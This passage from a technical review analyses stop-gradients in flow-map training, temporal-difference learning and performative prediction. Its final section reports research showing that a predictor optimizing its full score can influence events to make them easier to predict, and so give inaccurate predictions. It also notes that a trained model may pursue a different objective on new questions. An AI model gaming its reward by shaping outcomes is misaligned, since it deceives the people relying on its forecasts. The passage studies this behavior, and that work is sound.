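
Removing the stop-gradient changes this, because the random velocity then multiplies ∂f/∂x, just as y multiplies V in the coin game. Shen and colleagues give a one-dimensional Gaussian example in which the true map is no longer stationary. They attribute the failure to substituting the sample velocity for v in the loss, and note that full gradients of a correctly specified loss are sound.

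The MeanFlow update fails the symmetry test. At f = 0, nudging f in a direction h that doesn't depend on x changes the target by (b − a)∂h/∂a. With h₁ = a² and h₂ = a, the two sides of the symmetry condition differ by the average of (b − a)a², which is positive.

The flow still converges, and it has an exact solution. In terms of F, it is

dF/dt = (b − a)(∂F/∂a + (∂F/∂x)v),

where t is training time. Fix b and follow the map's output along a true path, as a function of the gap q = b − a. This output A obeys ∂A/∂t + q ∂A/∂q = 0, so it stays constant along curves on which q grows like e^t. After training for time t, the output at gap q is therefore what the initial map gave at gap qe^(−t), further along the same path. Written out, this is

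F_t(a, b, x) = F₀(a_t, b, F\*(a, a_t, x)), with a_t = b − e^(−t)(b − a).

The learned map follows the true path up to time a_t and uses the initial map for the rest of the jump. As training continues, a_t approaches b and the initial map's share of the jump shrinks to zero.

Take the velocity v = x, for which F\*(a, b, x) = xe^(b−a), and start from the map that leaves every point where it is. For the jump from time 0 to time 1, training gives F_t(0, 1, x) = x exp(1 − e^(−t)):

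| Training time t | True path followed until | Output for x = 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.718 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1.882 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 2.374 | 0.344 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 2.586 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.700 | 0.018 |

Late in training, the error shrinks by a factor of about e with each unit of time. Shen and colleagues show that in general, under mild conditions on the derivatives, the error is at most a constant times e^(−t)(b − a).

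They derive a similar formula for Lagrangian losses, which use the equation for moving the end of the jump instead of its start. In this formula, the learned map begins with the initial map and then follows the true flow, and the initial map's share again shrinks like e^(−t). The result for MeanFlow covers training from scratch, but the results for the other losses they study assume that the model has already learned the velocity field perfectly.

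To check the formulas, they simulated the flow on grids with one to five spatial dimensions. In four dimensions, the sizes of the simulated and predicted outputs had a correlation of 1.000000 over 220 million points. This confirms the solution of the equations, but it doesn't test how well the equations describe a neural network, because each grid value can move separately.

### Image quality and finite steps

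Shen and colleagues also used the principle to redesign two existing losses, Eulerian and Lagrangian self-distillation (ESD and LSD). These replace the unknown velocity with the model's own estimate and train that estimate at the same time. The original losses left a derivative of f outside the stop-gradient. The "slim" versions move it inside, so the principle applies and training no longer needs second derivatives. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 as Fréchet inception distances (FID), which compare the statistics of generated and real images, with lower values being better.

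| Loss | FID, 1 step | FID, 10 steps | FID, 100 steps | Peak memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, no stop-gradient | 34.3 | 11.8 | 4.9 | 64.6 |
| ESD, original | 122.0 | 18.7 | 5.8 | 50.0 |
| ESD, slim | 25.4 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 31.2 |
| LSD, no stop-gradient | 291.9 | 10.7 | 3.2 | 60.8 |
| LSD, original | 25.3 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 41.0 |
| LSD, slim | 47.6 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 26.9 |

Slim ESD was better than both alternatives at every number of steps. Slim LSD roughly matched the original placement with 10 or more steps, but was clearly worse with one step, which is the case flow maps are meant for. In short runs on ImageNet, the one-step FID was 128.7 for slim ESD and 195.1 for ESD with the original placement. It was 159.5 for slim LSD and 152.8 for LSD with the original placement, a difference within the variation between runs. The memory saving is the more consistent benefit.

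The convergence theory assumes that training runs in continuous time and that the model can represent any suitable function. Shen and colleagues caution that finite networks and stochastic gradient descent may behave differently.

Finite steps can make gradient descent diverge even without a network. Nath, Stanic and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Flow Map Training*, independently derived the same composition formulas. Their inner product doesn't weight inputs by how often they are sampled in training, so the sampling density controls how fast the true flow replaces the initial map. They prove that for every fixed step size η, there are arbitrarily small initial errors that make gradient descent diverge.

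For MeanFlow with a constant sampling density, an error of ε(b − a)^m in f shrinks as e^(−(m+1)t) under the flow, while a finite step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η(m + 1). With η = 0.1 and m = 20, the factor is −1.1, so the error grows nearly 14,000-fold in a hundred steps. With a smaller step size, errors still grow, but only at larger m.

Nath and colleagues show that dividing each step by (R + c)^p keeps the steps bounded if p is at least 0.5. Here R is the average squared difference between the model and its target, and c is a small constant. With p = 1, MeanFlow ends within a distance of order √η of the true map if R grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, this normalisation lowered the one-step FID from 10.62 to 5.46 at p = 0.75, but only to 6.32 at p = 1.5.

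A network's tangent kernel K spreads each correction to other inputs, so the function moves along −Kg instead of −g. If g is the gradient of a loss, that loss still falls. If g is a semi-gradient, no loss is guaranteed to fall, and a flow that converges when every output moves separately can diverge when the kernel links the outputs. This happens in a very small example from temporal-difference learning.

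### Temporal-difference learning

In reinforcement learning, the value V(s) of a state s is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference (TD) learning observes a transition from s to s′ with reward r and moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), holding this target constant. The coin game is a one-state example. By the regression principle, the stationary points solve the Bellman equation

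V = r̄ + γPV,

where r̄(s) is the mean reward and (PV)(s) is the average value of the next state.

Agazzi and Lu (2019), in *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, study the averaged flow in an inner product that weights states by their stationary distribution μ, the long-run share of time the process spends in each. With one free value per state, the function-space flow is dV/dt = r̄ + γPV − V. If V\* contains the true values, the error e = V − V\* follows

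de/dt = γPe − e.

Averaging over next states cannot increase the weighted norm. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and if s has distribution μ, so does s′. Hence ‖Pe‖ ≤ ‖e‖, and

d(½‖e‖²)/dt = γ⟨e, Pe⟩ − ‖e‖² ≤ −(1 − γ)‖e‖².

The error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t). Agazzi and Lu credit the contraction to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, who proved in 1997 that TD learning converges for models linear in their parameters when the states follow this distribution.

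With a different weighting of states, even one parameter is enough for divergence. Let a weight w give state A the value w and state B the value 2w. Every reward is zero, so w = 0 is exactly right. Training uses only transitions from A to B. The target for A is 2γw, and the derivative of A's value with respect to w is 1. The flow is therefore

dw/dt = 2γw − w = (2γ − 1)w.

If γ is greater than one half, w grows exponentially from any nonzero start. At γ = 0.9, it grows as e^(0.8t), reaching about 55 times its starting value by t = 5. A smaller step size doesn't prevent this, because the flow itself diverges.

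This follows from the tangent kernel, in which K(A, A) is 1 and K(B, A) is 2. Raising A's value by 0.1 therefore raises B's by 0.2 and the target by 0.2γ. When γ exceeds one half, the target moves more than A's value does, so the gap between them grows. If A and B had separate parameters, the target would stay fixed and A's value would converge to it. Without the stop-gradient, the loss would be (1 − 2γ)²w²/2, and gradient flow would bring w to zero for every γ except one half.

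Training on both states can also restore convergence. Suppose B leads back to A, and a fraction p of the updates happen at B. Each of these contributes 2(γw − 2w), so overall

dw/dt = (2γ − 1 − 3p)w.

Under the stationary distribution, p = ½, and w decays for every γ below 1. At γ = 0.9, w decays for any p above about 0.27.

For models that are nonlinear in their parameters, sampling states from the stationary distribution no longer guarantees convergence. Agazzi and Lu prove convergence in the lazy regime, where scaling up the output keeps the model close to linear. If the parameters can initially move every state's value independently, the values converge exponentially to the true ones. With fewer parameters than states, the model converges to a local solution. For the basic version of TD, the error of this solution can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times that of the best linearised approximation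 (10 times at γ = 0.9), plus a correction that vanishes as the scale grows.

In the mean-field limit, where neurons can move substantially, they show that under technical conditions every stationary distribution of neurons gives the true values. They could not prove that training reaches such a distribution.

### Convergence while the neurons move

*On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, October 2026) proves convergence for a modified rule, which adds random noise of strength τ and a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² on each neuron's parameters θ. If the target were fixed, the distribution of neurons would converge to a unique minimiser at a rate set by ρτ, where ρ measures how quickly the noisy dynamics settle. But the target depends on the current distribution, so the minimiser moves as the distribution changes. A constant L_p bounds how strongly the target's movement can disturb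 this convergence.

If ρτ > L_p, the map from a target distribution to its minimiser multiplies Wasserstein distances by at most L_p/(ρτ), which is less than 1, so the map has exactly one fixed point. The distribution of neurons converges to this fixed point at least as fast as e^(−(ρτ−L_p)t). The theorem assumes that states are bounded, as are the neurons' outputs and first derivatives. For smooth activations such as tanh, a large enough penalty λ guarantees that ρτ > L_p. Similarly, adding a penalty λw²/2 to the w and 2w example changes the flow to dw/dt = (2γ − 1 − λ)w, which is stable at γ = 0.9 once λ exceeds 0.8.

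The noise and the penalty that provide stability also pull the learned values away from the true ones. Suppose some distribution of neurons represents the true values exactly, and let D be its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a Gaussian with variance τ/λ. Settai and colleagues show that if states are drawn from the stationary distribution, the root-mean-square error of the limit is at most √(τD/(1 − γ)). They also extend the convergence proof to soft Q-learning, which learns the values of actions and can use data collected under a different policy.

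The results assume infinitely wide networks, continuous time and exact average updates, so they guarantee nothing for finite networks or sampled data. In experiments on two small video games, regularisation stopped the TD error from rising late in training on Asterix but made less difference on Breakout, where ordinary TD was already stable. Settai and colleagues did not estimate ρ or L_p in these games, so the experiments don't test the condition.

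### Predictions that influence their own outcome

A published prediction can change the event it describes. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the event's actual probability

q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A prediction p is accurate if it is a fixed point of q, meaning p = q(p), which here gives p = 0.5. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023) examines when training an AI system that answers questions with probabilities leads to such fixed points. It builds on earlier work on performative prediction, which studies models that influence the data they predict.

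Let the score be −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an event with probability q, the expected score is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

If q is held constant, the derivative with respect to p is 2(q − p). Semi-gradient training therefore follows

dp/dt = 2(0.2 + 0.6p − p) = 0.4 − 0.8p,

and p converges to 0.5 from every start.

Maximising the expected score takes the influence on q into account. Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.6p gives

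expected score = −0.2 − 0.2p(1 − p).

| Prediction p | Actual probability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.2000 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | −0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | −0.2000 |

The accurate prediction has the worst score, and the best-scoring predictions, 0 and 1, are each wrong by 0.2. As in the coin game, the full objective contains a variance term, here q(1 − q). A predictor can improve its score by making the event easier to predict, even if its prediction becomes less accurate.

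Treutlein and Hudson show more generally that, for any score that uniquely rewards honesty when the prediction has no influence, the fixed points are exactly the predictions optimal when q is held constant. They also prove that semi-gradient steps converge locally to a fixed point under conditions on q. For the quadratic score, the flow dp/dt = 2(q(p) − p) attracts nearby predictions if the slope of q at the fixed point is below 1. Repeatedly replacing p with q(p) needs a slope between −1 and 1 to converge.

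Ordinary online training already contains the stop-gradient, because the system makes a prediction, observes the outcome, and then differentiates the score with that outcome fixed. Other procedures, such as policy-gradient methods, estimate how changing the prediction changes the average score, including through its effect on the outcome. Selecting training settings for the best accumulated score could also favour systems that influence outcomes, even if each training step has a stop-gradient.

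Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest systems would predict only what they cannot influence. Among systems that can influence the world, they prefer those with a stop-gradient, because such systems report their actual beliefs and don't choose between fixed points to improve their score. But a fixed point can still be a bad outcome, and when there are several, the initial prediction and the details of the procedure determine which one training reaches. They do not analyse global convergence. They also warn that a trained model may pursue a different objective on new questions, even if training rewarded accurate predictions.
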